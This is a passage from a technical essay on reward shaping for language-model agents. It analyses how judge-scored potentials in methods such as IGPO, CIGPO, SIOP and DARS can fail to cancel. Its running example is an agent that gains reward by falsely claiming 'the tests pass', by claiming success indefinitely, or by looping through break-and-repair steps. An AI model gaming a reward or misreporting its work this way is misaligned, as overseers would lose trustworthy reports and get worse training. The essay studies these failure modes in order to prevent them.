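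We can't tell from these figures whether the trainer set the last potential to zero, because a nonzero one would also push the agent towards useful evidence. Two other experiments are just as ambiguous. In one, Xie and colleagues adjusted α to keep the average turn reward within a chosen range. A range of 0.05 to 0.3 improved all three models they tried, but with 0.3 to 1.0 one improved slightly, one stayed level with PPO and one got worse. A large α would have this effect if the last score competed with the reward for a correct answer, but it could also have this effect when the last potential is zero, by making the updates noisier.

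The other experiment replaced the 7B agent's teacher with other models. Accuracy fell to 30.0% with one replacement and 29.0% with another, well below the accuracy reached without any shaping. Again, a leftover from an unsuitable teacher could have pulled the agent towards the wrong searches, or an unhelpful potential could have slowed its learning.

### Paying the gain on every turn but the last

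*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses as its potential the average log-probability per token that the agent itself assigns to the correct answer, computed after each turn. The method, IGPO, rewards every turn before the last with the rise in this number, called the information gain. The last turn, in which the agent answers, receives only the outcome reward R. R is the answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, or a penalty if the format is invalid.

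With n turns and γ = 1, as in their experiments, the rewards before any rescaling add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ₋₁ − Φₙ₋₂) + R = R + Φₙ₋₁ − Φ₀.

Nothing subtracts the judge's last score, Φₙ₋₁, because the answer turn has no shaping reward. Grześ proposed this arrangement in his thesis and later rejected it. Φ₀ is the same for every attempt at a question, so the agent's objective is R + Φₙ₋₁. The agent gets more reward for a good answer, and also for a transcript that makes the correct answer look probable just before it replies.

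One of Wang and colleagues' transcripts shows the size of the second part. The agent has to find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. It first looks up Augusta Marie, then her parents, then her mother's date of birth. The gains are −0.39, 0.45 and 0.78, and the answer is correct, so R is 1. The total is 1.84, of which 0.84 is leftover.

The leftover changes the ranking of two policies if the worse one has the higher expected Φₙ₋₁, and the gap is larger than the gap in expected R. Suppose one policy has an expected R of 0.8 and leaves the correct answer with a typical probability of 0.3 per token, while another has an expected R of 0.6 and leaves it with 0.9. Ignoring the shared Φ₀, their totals are 0.8 + log 0.3 = −0.40 and 0.6 + log 0.9 = 0.49, so the less accurate policy ranks higher.

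Such a case could arise because of how IGPO measures the probability. It places the correct answer after a fixed thought, "Now there's enough information to answer", and so measures how likely the agent would be to give that answer without thinking further. The real agent can reason before it answers. It may be able to work out which of two film directors is younger from two documents that give their birth years, but the probability may stay low until that comparison is in the transcript. The agent would get more reward for finding a page that states the answer outright, even if it would have answered correctly either way.

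The leftover can't change which answer is best once the agent stops searching, because Φₙ₋₁ is already fixed by then. It does affect which searches the agent makes and when it stops. For example, a search that raises the probability per token from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 0.17 to the total, even if the agent already had enough information to answer.

IGPO also rescales the rewards within each group of 16 attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average gain, μ, from each gain and divides by the standard deviation, σ. The gains then add up to

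(Φₙ₋₁ − Φ₀ − (n − 1)μ)/σ.

If the average gain μ is positive, each extra search now carries a penalty of μ/σ, so it raises the total reward only if its gain is above average. IGPO rescales the outcome rewards separately, so the weight of the leftover term relative to the reward for a correct answer varies from question to question.

### The leftover as a separate reward in CIGPO

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) uses the same scheme for an agent that reads numbered blocks of evidence from a fixed collection. It takes the probabilities from a frozen reference model and multiplies the gains by a weight w that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 during training. The rewards in an episode add up to R + w(Φₙ₋₁ − Φ₀).

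CIGPO, however, updates each reading turn using only that turn's own gain, and uses R only for the answer turn. A search would therefore get no credit for making a later one possible. In the Holstein-Gottorp example, the first search would count as −0.39, whereas IGPO's running total also credits it with the later gains and the correct answer. Even a final potential of zero wouldn't restore the theorem's guarantee, because CIGPO doesn't optimise the sum in which the potentials cancel.

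Dou reports the average total gain, Φₙ₋₁ − Φ₀, for 3,972 transcripts. The last column below multiplies it by the highest weight, 0.3.

| Result | Transcripts | Average total gain | Gain × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.22 |
| partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 0.98 |
| wrong, valid format | 1,251 | 2.10 | 0.63 |
| invalid format | 520 | 2.97 | 0.89 |

On average, the leftover is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, in line with the task reward. It is also 0.26 higher for invalid replies than for valid wrong ones, but the penalty of −2 for an invalid format more than offsets this. The table combines different questions, and Dou cautions that the higher gains may reflect easier questions. These averages therefore don't show whether the better of two attempts at the *same* question has the higher gain, which is what matters for training.

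CIGPO is meant to keep training from stalling. Dou compared it with GRPO, a common method that learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. With only the outcome reward, GRPO brought a 3B model to an F1 of 0.430 after 50 steps. By step 150, every reply had an invalid format and received the same −2, so there were no differences to learn from and the model never recovered. With CIGPO, F1 reached 0.518 at step 200. Dou ran each method once, with only two attempts per question, which makes tied rewards more likely than in larger groups.

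The share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0% in the second half of the CIGPO run, while F1 kept rising. The leftover is unlikely to have made the agent give up correct answers for information gain, because the answer turn is trained only on F1, which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers.

### When the last score tracks correctness

This kind of leftover may do little harm and may even help. The agent doesn't know the correct answer during training, so it can't raise that answer's probability just by sounding confident. If it commits to the wrong name, the probability of the right one will usually fall. The coding agent, by contrast, can always get 0.9 by writing "the tests pass".

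Keeping the final potential can also provide a signal when every attempt fails, which is why Hu and colleagues do so in *Tev*. Among a search agent's failed attempts, the one that found better evidence then gets a higher total reward.

This defence depends on evidence about particular judges, agents and tasks. The 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee policy invariance once the last score stays in the return, and Wang and colleagues don't claim it. They argue that maximising information gain lowers a bound on the errors that build up over a transcript, assuming that the gain is linked to the quality of the reasoning.

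Their most informative experiment trained agents on each reward separately. The scores are average F1 over seven sets of questions, multiplied by 100.

| Rewards | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

If the final potential were zero, the gains alone would give every attempt at a question the same total, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. So the agents trained only on the gains must have learned from the part that doesn't cancel. They slightly outperformed the agents trained only on outcomes, which is good evidence that this part tracked correctness in these tasks, though not equally well in all of them. The 7B model trained only on gains did better than the one trained only on outcomes on the four sets that require combining facts, but worse on the three that mostly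 ask for a single fact.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the information gain "is not subject to reward hacking", meaning that the agent can't exploit it at the expense of the task. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that no such exploitation ruined these runs. They also took questions that both the IGPO agent and the outcome-only agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining text. For the 7B model, Gemini recovered the answer from 92.0% of the IGPO transcripts and 89.0% of the others. The IGPO agent had evidently collected somewhat better evidence, and the leftover rewards an agent for doing that.

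The probability can be misleading when the reference answer is too narrow. One training question asks who wrote *Childhood*, and the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a memoir of that name by Nathalie Sarraute, who is also a correct answer, but its gain was −0.81. The outcome reward was also wrong, at zero, so the leftover made the error larger. The measurement can also be noisy. In one of Xie and colleagues' transcripts, a search returned the correct answer, *Watchmen*, but the teacher's probability for it went down.

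An independent comparison found much smaller benefits. In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a local search engine and measured the share of exactly correct answers to questions that require several facts. IGPO scored 43.43% against 43.19% for GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B, and 44.88% against 46.02% with the newer Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues attribute the small benefits to the way IGPO rescales and adds up the gains. The version they describe uses plain probabilities and rescales gains and outcomes together. Their explanation can't be the whole one, because Wang and colleagues also tested that combination and it still scored 58.7 with the 7B model, against 51.9 for outcomes only.

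Among other changes, Chen and colleagues' own method compares each gain only with gains from the same turn of other attempts. It still gives the answer turn only the outcome reward, so nothing subtracts the gains from earlier turns. With Qwen3-4B, it raised accuracy on the same questions to 48.06%.

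## Which ways of scoring stop the rewards from cancelling?

Setting the final potential to zero removes the judge's last score from the return. The other scores cancel only if the trainer adds and subtracts the same number for each point in the episode, fixes that number before the agent's next action, and uses the differences as rewards without altering them. Several common procedures break one of these conditions, even though their rewards still look like changes in a score.

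### Scores given in hindsight

A trainer can call the judge once, after the episode ends, instead of after every turn. The trainer gives it the whole transcript, including the outcome, and requests a score for each point. But the score for an early point can then depend on what the agent did later.

In any single episode, the shaping rewards still add up to −Φ₀ if the final potential is zero, but the agent can now influence Φ₀. Suppose γ is 1 and a judge reads the finished transcript before scoring the starting point. It gives a score of 0.6, or 0.2 if the agent wrote along the way that the bug was unusually hard. The shaping rewards add up to −0.6 in the first case and −0.2 in the second, so the agent gains 0.4 by making that comment.

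A trainer can prevent this by basing the first score on the request alone. The later hindsight scores then cancel over the whole episode, but they can still mislead a learner that credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. Many learners do this, because an action normally can't affect earlier rewards. From step t onwards the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ, which can depend on action t if the judge scores in hindsight. Forbes and colleagues prove that a trainer can make bonuses harmless by deducting them on the last step. For this reason, their proof assumes that the bonuses are "future-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on later actions.

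### A potential that refers to the agent's own answer

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, build hindsight into the potential itself. Their method, SIOP, trains search agents without knowing the correct answers. The agent makes four attempts at each question, and a separate model groups the final answers by meaning. Each group c gets a weight q(c), which is higher if more attempts ended in that group and if the retrieved documents support it. For an attempt that ends in group c, the potential after turn t is

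Φₜ = q(c) × log p(c | transcript up to turn t),

where p is the probability that a frozen copy of the agent gives to a few answers from that group. The trainer can't compute even Φ₀ until the attempt is over, because c depends on the final answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. The group with the correct date has a weight of 0.70. Its probability starts at 0.147, falls to 0.019 after a search whose first result is about someone else, rises to 0.025 after a better search, and reaches 0.810 once the agent has written its answer. The gains add up to 0.70 × log(0.810/0.147) = 1.19. The starting potential contributes 1.34 to this sum and the final potential only −0.15, because by then the transcript contains the answer.

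This start term favours answers that looked unlikely at first. Suppose another attempt at the same question ends in a rival group with a weight of 0.30, and the group's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.810. The attempt's gains add up to 2.01. SIOP halves the gains and adds half of q(c) on the last turn, which gives 0.95 for the well-supported answer and 1.15 for the rival. The rival would still score higher if the final potential were set to zero, with a total of 1.19 against 1.02.

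I expect the weights to limit such cases, but the paper's tests don't measure how often they occur. The tests show that the gains helped on average. A 4B agent answered exactly correctly 36.0% of the time with the gains and 34.6% without them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 36.7%, but on TriviaQA it fell from 62.7% to 60.4%. Hu and colleagues call the reward potential-based, which is correct for each attempt taken separately, but the theorem doesn't cover a potential that the agent's own answers determine.

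### Dividing the outcome among the turns

A judge can also divide the task's outcome reward R among the turns of a conversation. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a baseline for training assistants that tutor, edit documents or give medical recommendations. The judge reads the finished conversation and gives each turn k a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. The turn's reward is wₖR.

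The rewards add up to R whatever the weights are. Bahrpeyma classes such methods separately from shaping because they redistribute the task's reward without adding to it. The weights therefore don't change how policies rank by total reward, but a learner that counts only later rewards can still make the wrong choice, as with the hindsight potentials. For example, a tutor might ask a useful question in its first turn and then choose between a plain answer and a long, impressive explanation.

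| Second turn | Chance of success | Judge's weight for the second turn | Expected total reward | Expected reward from the second turn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| long explanation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The plain answer is better, but the learner prefers the explanation because it takes credit away from the first turn.

Wang and colleagues try three update rules. Their version of PPO counts rewards from the current turn and later ones, so this mistake can occur from the second turn onwards. Their versions of GRPO and the similar RLOO count only the current turn's reward, so it can occur in the first turn too. If a clarifying question leads to success 90% of the time but gets a weight of 0.3, it earns 0.27 on average. An immediate guess that succeeds half the time but gets a weight of 0.8 earns more, 0.40.

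Even weights that don't depend on the content can favour long conversations. In another baseline, the weights are random and average 1/K in a conversation of K turns. After the first turn of a successful conversation, on average half of R is still to come if the conversation has two turns, and three quarters if it has four. A learner that counts only later rewards therefore has an incentive to prolong the conversation.

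The paper's method uses a learned reward model instead of a judge. Its normalised version still divides R according to scores from all the turns, so the same bias is possible. It outperformed the judge baseline, but we can't tell from this comparison how much bias either had. Crediting every turn with the full R would avoid the bias but would lose the turn-by-turn detail that the weights were supposed to provide.

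### Using hindsight without changing the reward

Hindsight can also help estimate an action's value in the original task. Suppose an agent chooses repair in 50% of its runs from some point, but in 80% of the runs that go on to succeed. By Bayes' theorem, success is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely after a repair as it is on average from that point. If the average success rate is 40%, the rate after a repair is 64%.

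*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts this calculation by putting the outcome in a language model's prompt and estimating how likely the earlier action was given that outcome. The method leaves the outcome reward unchanged and adds no hindsight potential whose terms would need to cancel, but the result still depends on the model's estimate. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, cautions that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from an action's contribution.

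*TreeHCA* (2026) uses hindsight scores mainly to choose which turns to revisit and which alternative actions to try. It corrects for this selective sampling and assigns credit based on how the continuations turn out, so a misleading score can waste computation but less directly affects what the agent learns to prefer.

### Scores for the proposed action

A judge may score an action before the environment responds, for instance by reading a command that the agent is about to run. If the trainer uses this score as the potential at the moment of choice, the potential depends on the action. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan studied such potentials in 2003. In their "look-ahead" version, the shaping reward is

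F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the next action. Each action's value falls by its own score, so the judge's favourite can look worst unless the agent adds the score back before comparing actions. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) found a similar problem in experiments. Agents struggled with potentials that were positive whenever they took the optimal action, and they sometimes did well with misaligned ones.

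The "look-back" version avoids the problem by paying an action's score immediately and subtracting it on the next step:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a)/γ.

On transcripts, this is an ordinary potential assigned to the point after the action. The last action's score must still be replaced by zero. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls advice uniform if it gives every action in a state the same score. Uniform advice needs no correction in either version.

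In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues thought they had found a way to avoid adding the score back. A person specifies rewards for actions, and a second value function, Φ, learns from the negative of those rewards. Once Φ has settled, the shaping rewards match the person's rewards on average. In their derivation, the agent has to add back only the initial potential Φ₀, so starting Φ at zero would make the correction unnecessary.

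In tests of the method with helpful advice, the agent learned faster. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues tested unhelpful advice in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). They put an agent in a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3 and rewarded it for moving away from the goal. It did not settle on the shortest route, even with more exploration, because at step t the agent has to add back the current potential Φₜ, not the initial potential Φ₀.

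With the correct term, the agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But good advice now made the agent learn more slowly than no advice. Φ kept falling as the agent learned, so the agent was adding back a more negative value of Φ than the trainer had used for the earlier shaping rewards. Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward unchanged and used the advice only to bias the choice of actions, reducing the advice's influence to zero over training. This agent recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice.

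Other researchers kept the advice in the reward. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* estimates the values of the task reward and the bonus separately, and changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are best. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the method improved on the uncorrected bonus, unlike earlier corrections. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates, so it offers less protection early in training.

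### Two readings of the same transcript

If the trainer asks for a "before" score and an "after" score at every turn, the judge reads each intermediate transcript twice. Let Aₜ be its score when the agent arrives at point t and Bₜ its score when the agent leaves. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards for n turns add up to

(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) + … + (Aₙ₋₁ − Bₙ₋₁) − B₀.

Storing each score and using it twice makes every bracket zero. If the trainer instead calls the judge again for the second use, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, each bracket has a variance of 0.02. An episode of 50 turns has 49 brackets, so the total variance is 49 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.99. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.0, compared with 0.1 for stored scores.

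This noise averages out, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. But it is as large as the reward for fixing the bug, and the trainer would need to average over about 100 episodes to reduce it to the level that stored scores give in one episode.

Real judges can give the same response different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each response, and at least one in five differed from the most frequent score. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases in a conversation benchmark. Averages over many items vary much less. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 200 items per task ten times each with GPT-4o Mini, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021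 wide. A judge can therefore be reliable for comparing models but too noisy for scoring every turn twice.

The objective changes if the two readings differ systematically. For example, the "after" prompt might draw attention to what the agent has just achieved and raise the score by 0.02. The agent would then gain 0.18 in a 10-turn episode and 0.98 in a 50-turn one, so it would have a reason to take more turns.

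Bahrpeyma describes a similar mismatch when a learner reuses old episodes after the potential has changed. Suppose a new version of the judge scores everything 0.2 higher. If the trainer updates the arrival scores but keeps the old departure scores, a 50-turn episode gains 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 in shaping reward. Updating both restores the cancellation, although the learner's targets still shift with each new version.

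### Asking whether a step made progress

If the judge is asked how much progress each step made, the rewards may not cancel when the agent returns to an earlier state. Suppose an agent breaks a passing test and then restores the file. The judge might give −0.2 for the slip and 0.5 for the repair. The agent is then back where it started with 0.3 more reward, and it can repeat the two steps to earn more. If the judge instead scored the repository at 0.7 before the slip, 0.5 after it, and 0.7 again after the repair, the undiscounted changes would be −0.2 and 0.2, which sum to zero.

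Progress rewards, like any bonus, can be written as changes in some potential on transcripts, but the final value of that potential is the accumulated reward, not zero.

Harutyunyan and colleagues observed this kind of loop in a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for every move right or down, and its performance got worse as it learned to collect these rewards. With their discount of 0.99, alternating between right and left for a long time earns a discounted total of about 50, while the direct route earns less than 35, even with a reward of 1 at the goal.

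*CriticSearch* (2025) scores search agents in a similar way. A frozen language model reads the whole search and the correct answer, then labels each turn Good or Bad. The trainer converts the labels into rewards and normalises them. The model can label redundant searches Bad, which reduces the reward for simple repetition. But the rewards need not cancel, so an agent may still gain by splitting one useful search into two that both look useful.

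*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DARS, a method that asks a model for facts instead of amounts of progress, so the rewards still cancel. DARS represents a task as a graph of requirements. An annotator model reads the finished transcript and marks when each requirement was met, broken or repaired, and a fixed formula turns these marks into a potential between 0 and 1. Meeting a requirement that is already met earns nothing, and the rewards over a loop that returns to the same marks add up to zero.

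DARS then limits the size of each reward, usually to between −0.3 and 0.3 before scaling, which can again stop the rewards around a loop from cancelling. In the paper's example, the third of four requirements depends on the first two, and the fourth depends on the third. If all four are met and the agent breaks the first, the third and fourth lose part of their weight. The next table shows the calculation with the decay setting λ = 1.

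| Event | Potential after it | Change | Reward after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| break the first requirement | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.30 |
| repair the error | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| show that the requirement is met again | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The changes add up to zero, but the rewards add up to 0.25 because the limit reduces the one large loss by more than it reduces the gains.

Chen and colleagues recognise that clipping, discounting and normalisation can stop the rewards from cancelling, and they do not claim policy invariance. In their tests, DARS raised the success rate on simulated household tasks by up to 10 percentage points over GiGPO, the method they built on. An agent could exploit the loop, but they don't report that one did.

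### Subtracting an average from every turn

IGPO penalizes extra searches because it subtracts an average reward μ from every turn, as many other trainers do. If μ is negative, this subtraction rewards longer episodes instead.

A correct potential can easily produce shaping rewards with a negative average. Suppose γ is 1, the first score is 0.3, the final potential is zero, and episodes last six turns on average. The shaping rewards add up to −0.3 in every episode, so their average per turn, μ, is −0.05. Subtracting μ gives the agent an extra 0.05 per turn. A failed run of 26 turns then earns −0.3 + 26 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as a run that fixes the bug in six turns. As runs get longer, μ moves closer to zero, but runs of above-average length still get a net bonus.

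SIOP pools the rewards of all turns in the four attempts at a question, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In the birthday example, its formula gives rewards of about −0.73, 0.10 and 1.57. If all four attempts looked like this, the mean would be 0.32 and the standard deviation 0.95, so normalisation would subtract 0.33 for each extra turn. Hu and colleagues found that SIOP agents searched less than agents trained with two other methods that don't use correct answers. They attribute this to less redundant searching, but the per-turn penalty could also have reduced searching, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

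Subtracting one average from the total reward of every attempt at a question is harmless, because all the attempts lose the same amount. A trainer can also subtract an average from each turn's reward and add it back at the end. Forbes and colleagues do this by subtracting the average bonus at every step but the last, then setting the last bonus so that the discounted total is zero.

Dividing the rewards by a different standard deviation at each turn also stops them from cancelling. Suppose a point has a potential of 0.5, and the trainer divides the reward for arriving there by 0.1 and the reward for leaving by 0.2. The trainer then adds 5 for that potential on arrival and subtracts only 2.5 on leaving, so 2.5 remains in the total.

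### Undiscounted changes in a discounted return

The last error is to pay Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ but discount the return with γ below 1. The reward is then larger than the correct one by (1 − γ)Φₜ₊₁, so the discounted sum becomes

γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ).

The final bracket contains every score after the first, so an agent can increase it by reaching a high score early and staying there. With γ = 0.9 and a final potential of zero, the coding agent's plans have the following values.

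| Plan | Expected task return | Discounted shaping sum | Expected shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| repair three times, submit | 0.64 | −0.22 | 0.42 |
| claim forever | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| claim, repair six times, submit | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The first plan is best for the task, but the third now earns the most. The agent claims success at once, keeps the high score while it makes repairs, and delays submitting because submitting loses that score. Making claims forever also earns more than the honest plan, even though the final potential is zero and the judge is perfectly consistent.

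Negative potentials instead encourage the agent to finish early. With γ = 0.99, a log-probability of −3 subtracts an extra 0.03 from the reward at each step. SIOP's equations combine undiscounted changes in potential with a discounted return, but its experiments use γ = 1, where the extra term disappears. DARS also puts undiscounted changes into GiGPO's return, so it has this extra term whenever γ is below 1.

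## Does an unchanged objective mean that the agent learns the right behaviour?

The theorems so far compare policies by their returns. They don't show which policy a training algorithm will find, or how long the search will take. Both depend on how the algorithm uses the rewards.

### Potentials in policy-gradient training

Trainers of language-model agents mostly use policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version, the trainer raises or lowers the probability of each action according to the return that followed it, Gₜ. The update for step t is

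Gₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where π(a | h) is the probability of action a after transcript h, and ∇ gives the change in the network's parameters that raises a quantity fastest.

With a final potential of zero, shaping changes the return from step t to Gₜ − Φₜ, so the update loses Φₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ). If the judge fixes Φₜ before the agent acts, the average of this lost term over the agent's possible actions is

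Φₜ × Σₐ π(a | h) ∇log π(a | h) = Φₜ × Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = Φₜ × ∇1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The potential is a baseline, a number that a trainer can subtract from the return without changing the average update.

Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to start with a repair or a claim and follows the best plan afterwards. With γ = 0.9, starting with a repair has a value of 0.638 and starting with a claim has a value of 0.574. If a parameter controls this choice, its ∇log π is ½ for a repair and −½ for a claim, so the average update is ¼ × (0.638 − 0.574) = 0.016. Shaping lowers both values by 0.3, and the average update is still ¼ × (0.338 − 0.274) = 0.016. If the agent has already made a claim, shaping lowers both values by 0.9, which also leaves the average update unchanged. The immediate reward of 0.51 for a first claim doesn't make claims more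 likely on average, because the return from that step also includes the later loss.

Shaping changes how much individual updates vary. If half the episodes from some point succeed, Gₜ is 1 or 0 and its average square is 0.5. Subtracting a potential of 0.5 reduces the average square to 0.25, which makes the updates steadier. Subtracting a potential of 10, similar in size to the hostile potential that Hounwanou and colleagues tried, raises it to 90.5. The average update is still correct, but estimating it accurately takes far more episodes.

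The baseline argument also limits how much shaping can help these methods. If the agent's current policy never succeeds, the average update is zero with or without shaping, so even a good baseline can't guide the agent towards its first success.

PPO trains a value network to predict returns and subtracts the prediction from the return. Once the network predicts shaped returns correctly, it outputs V − Φₜ, where V is the value without shaping. Subtracting this from the shaped return Gₜ − Φₜ leaves Gₜ − V, so the potential cancels. The potential still affects learning while the network is inaccurate, particularly if the trainer uses the network's predictions in place of complete returns.

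PPO usually controls this reliance with the setting λ. To estimate how good an action was, PPO adds up the terms r + γV(next) − V(current), with a discount of γλ per step. The sum is the complete return minus V(current) when λ is 1, and only the first term when λ is 0. With λ = 0 and an untrained value network that always outputs zero, the estimate for a first claim is its shaping reward, 0.51, and the estimate for a first repair is −0.03. So the potential influences the agent early in training, which can help or hurt, until the network has learned to predict the later deductions.

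### Judges in place of value networks

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this early steering permanent. A frozen model with 32 billion parameters matches the agent's transcript to a milestone on a list for the task, and that milestone's value, between 0 and 1, becomes the potential. The trainer computes the usual shaping rewards but sums them with a discount of γρ instead of γ. The intermediate scores cancel if ρ is 1, but part of each score stays in the return if ρ is smaller, and Zhao and colleagues state that the method then no longer guarantees policy invariance.

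The formula is the one PPO uses with λ, except that the judge's score replaces the value network's estimate. Zhao and colleagues also keep the potential of the last transcript. The formula would introduce no bias if the score equalled the expected future return, but their judge scores the progress the agent has already made.

Suppose the judge scores the agent's claims as if they were true. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and a final potential of zero, a claim followed by a submission earns 0.51 − 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.11 from the first step. A repair followed by a submission earns −0.03 + 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.06. The trainer would therefore reinforce the claim more strongly than the repair.

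Zhao and colleagues' judge did better. They trained three models on simulated household tasks and simulated science experiments, with three runs each, and compared their method with GRPO rewarded only for the final outcome. Their method raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain was from 66.4% to 74.7%, for a 7B model on the science tasks. But the judge used information that GRPO did not use, because Zhao and colleagues wrote each task's milestones from its description and a successful expert run. Some of the gain may also come from how credit is assigned, since their method gives each step its own credit while their version of GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit.

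That version of GRPO would gain nothing from correct shaping. Suppose four attempts at a request earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the judge's first score is 0.3. The shaped totals are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 with or without shaping. The updates are therefore the same, even though the judge has scored every step. If all four attempts fail, these differences from the average are zero in both cases.

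### A learner that stores values by state

Q-learning doesn't add up the rewards of a whole episode. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and after every step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state).

The later deductions affect how the learner values an action only through its estimate for the next state. If that estimate doesn't distinguish between transcripts with different scores, the potentials may not cancel in the learner's estimates, even though they cancel in every episode.

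Suppose the learner stores one set of values for "bug present" and another for "bug fixed". It learns from stored data, with γ = 0.9 and no step limit. For each action in each state, half the records come from transcripts that already contain a claim. The judge's score is 0.3 before a claim and 0.9 after one, and the final potential is zero.

| Action when the bug is present | Shaping reward with no earlier claim | Shaping reward after a claim | Average in the stored data |
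|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.21 |
| repair | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| submit | −0.30 | −0.90 | −0.60 |

Claiming success returns the agent to the same state, so each update sets the estimated value of a claim to the average reward of 0.21 plus 0.9 times the previous estimate. Starting from zero, the estimate rises to 0.21, then 0.40, then 0.57, and settles at 0.21/(1 − 0.9) = 2.1, which is more than the task's top reward of 1. The estimated value of a repair is −0.06 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.83, because claims look just as valuable once the bug is fixed. By these estimates, the best policy is to claim success forever. Its true shaped return from the start is −0.30, while repairing the bug until it is fixed and then submitting would earn 0.52.

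The error arises because the learner adds one score when it arrives at a point and subtracts a different one when it leaves. A claim always leads to a transcript that scores 0.9, so the learner adds 0.9 on arrival. But it continues from an average over all transcripts with the bug present, and subtracts only their mean score, 0.6, on departure.

A state-determined potential could not produce this. Every visit to "bug present" would have the same score Φ, so a claim would earn 0.9Φ − Φ = −0.1Φ. Repeating the claim forever would earn −Φ in total, the same amount that shaping subtracts from every other plan. A state-determined potential therefore protects a learner that can see only the state.

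Fresh data would correct the estimate of 2.1. Once the agent claims success at every step, every claim after the first in an episode earns −0.09. The estimate for a claim then falls towards −0.9, so repairing the bug looks better again.

The correction may not last if the learner discards old data. Once the agent has stopped making claims, most records of "bug present" again come from transcripts without a claim, and the learner estimates the state's value at about 0.52. It then values an occasional exploratory claim at 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.98. The learner can alternate between repairing and claiming for a long time.

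Learning from complete returns avoids the endless loop, since the return after a claim includes the later loss, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose every claim in the data is a first claim, half the repairs follow a claim, and the agent acts well afterwards. The claims then average 0.74 − 0.3 = 0.44 and the repairs average 0.82 − 0.6 = 0.22. Repair is the better action but looks worse because its records come from transcripts with higher scores.

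The problem disappears if the learner reads the transcript. It can then store separate values for transcripts with and without a claim, so the two deductions no longer mix. Here the learner could read just the true state and the judge's latest score instead of the whole transcript, because these determine the next score after each action. A language-model agent normally reads its own transcript, so the danger is greater for a robot controller that reads joint positions while a judge scores a video of the whole attempt.

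### Slot machines and levers

Several experiments used potentials that depend on more than the present state. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent with a memory to play a game with two slot-machine arms. One arm, chosen at random, pays out 90% of the time and the other pays out 10%, and the agent has ten pulls. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first, and it was set to zero after the tenth pull. Two games with the same good arm and the same number of pulls left can have different counts, so the potential depends on the history.

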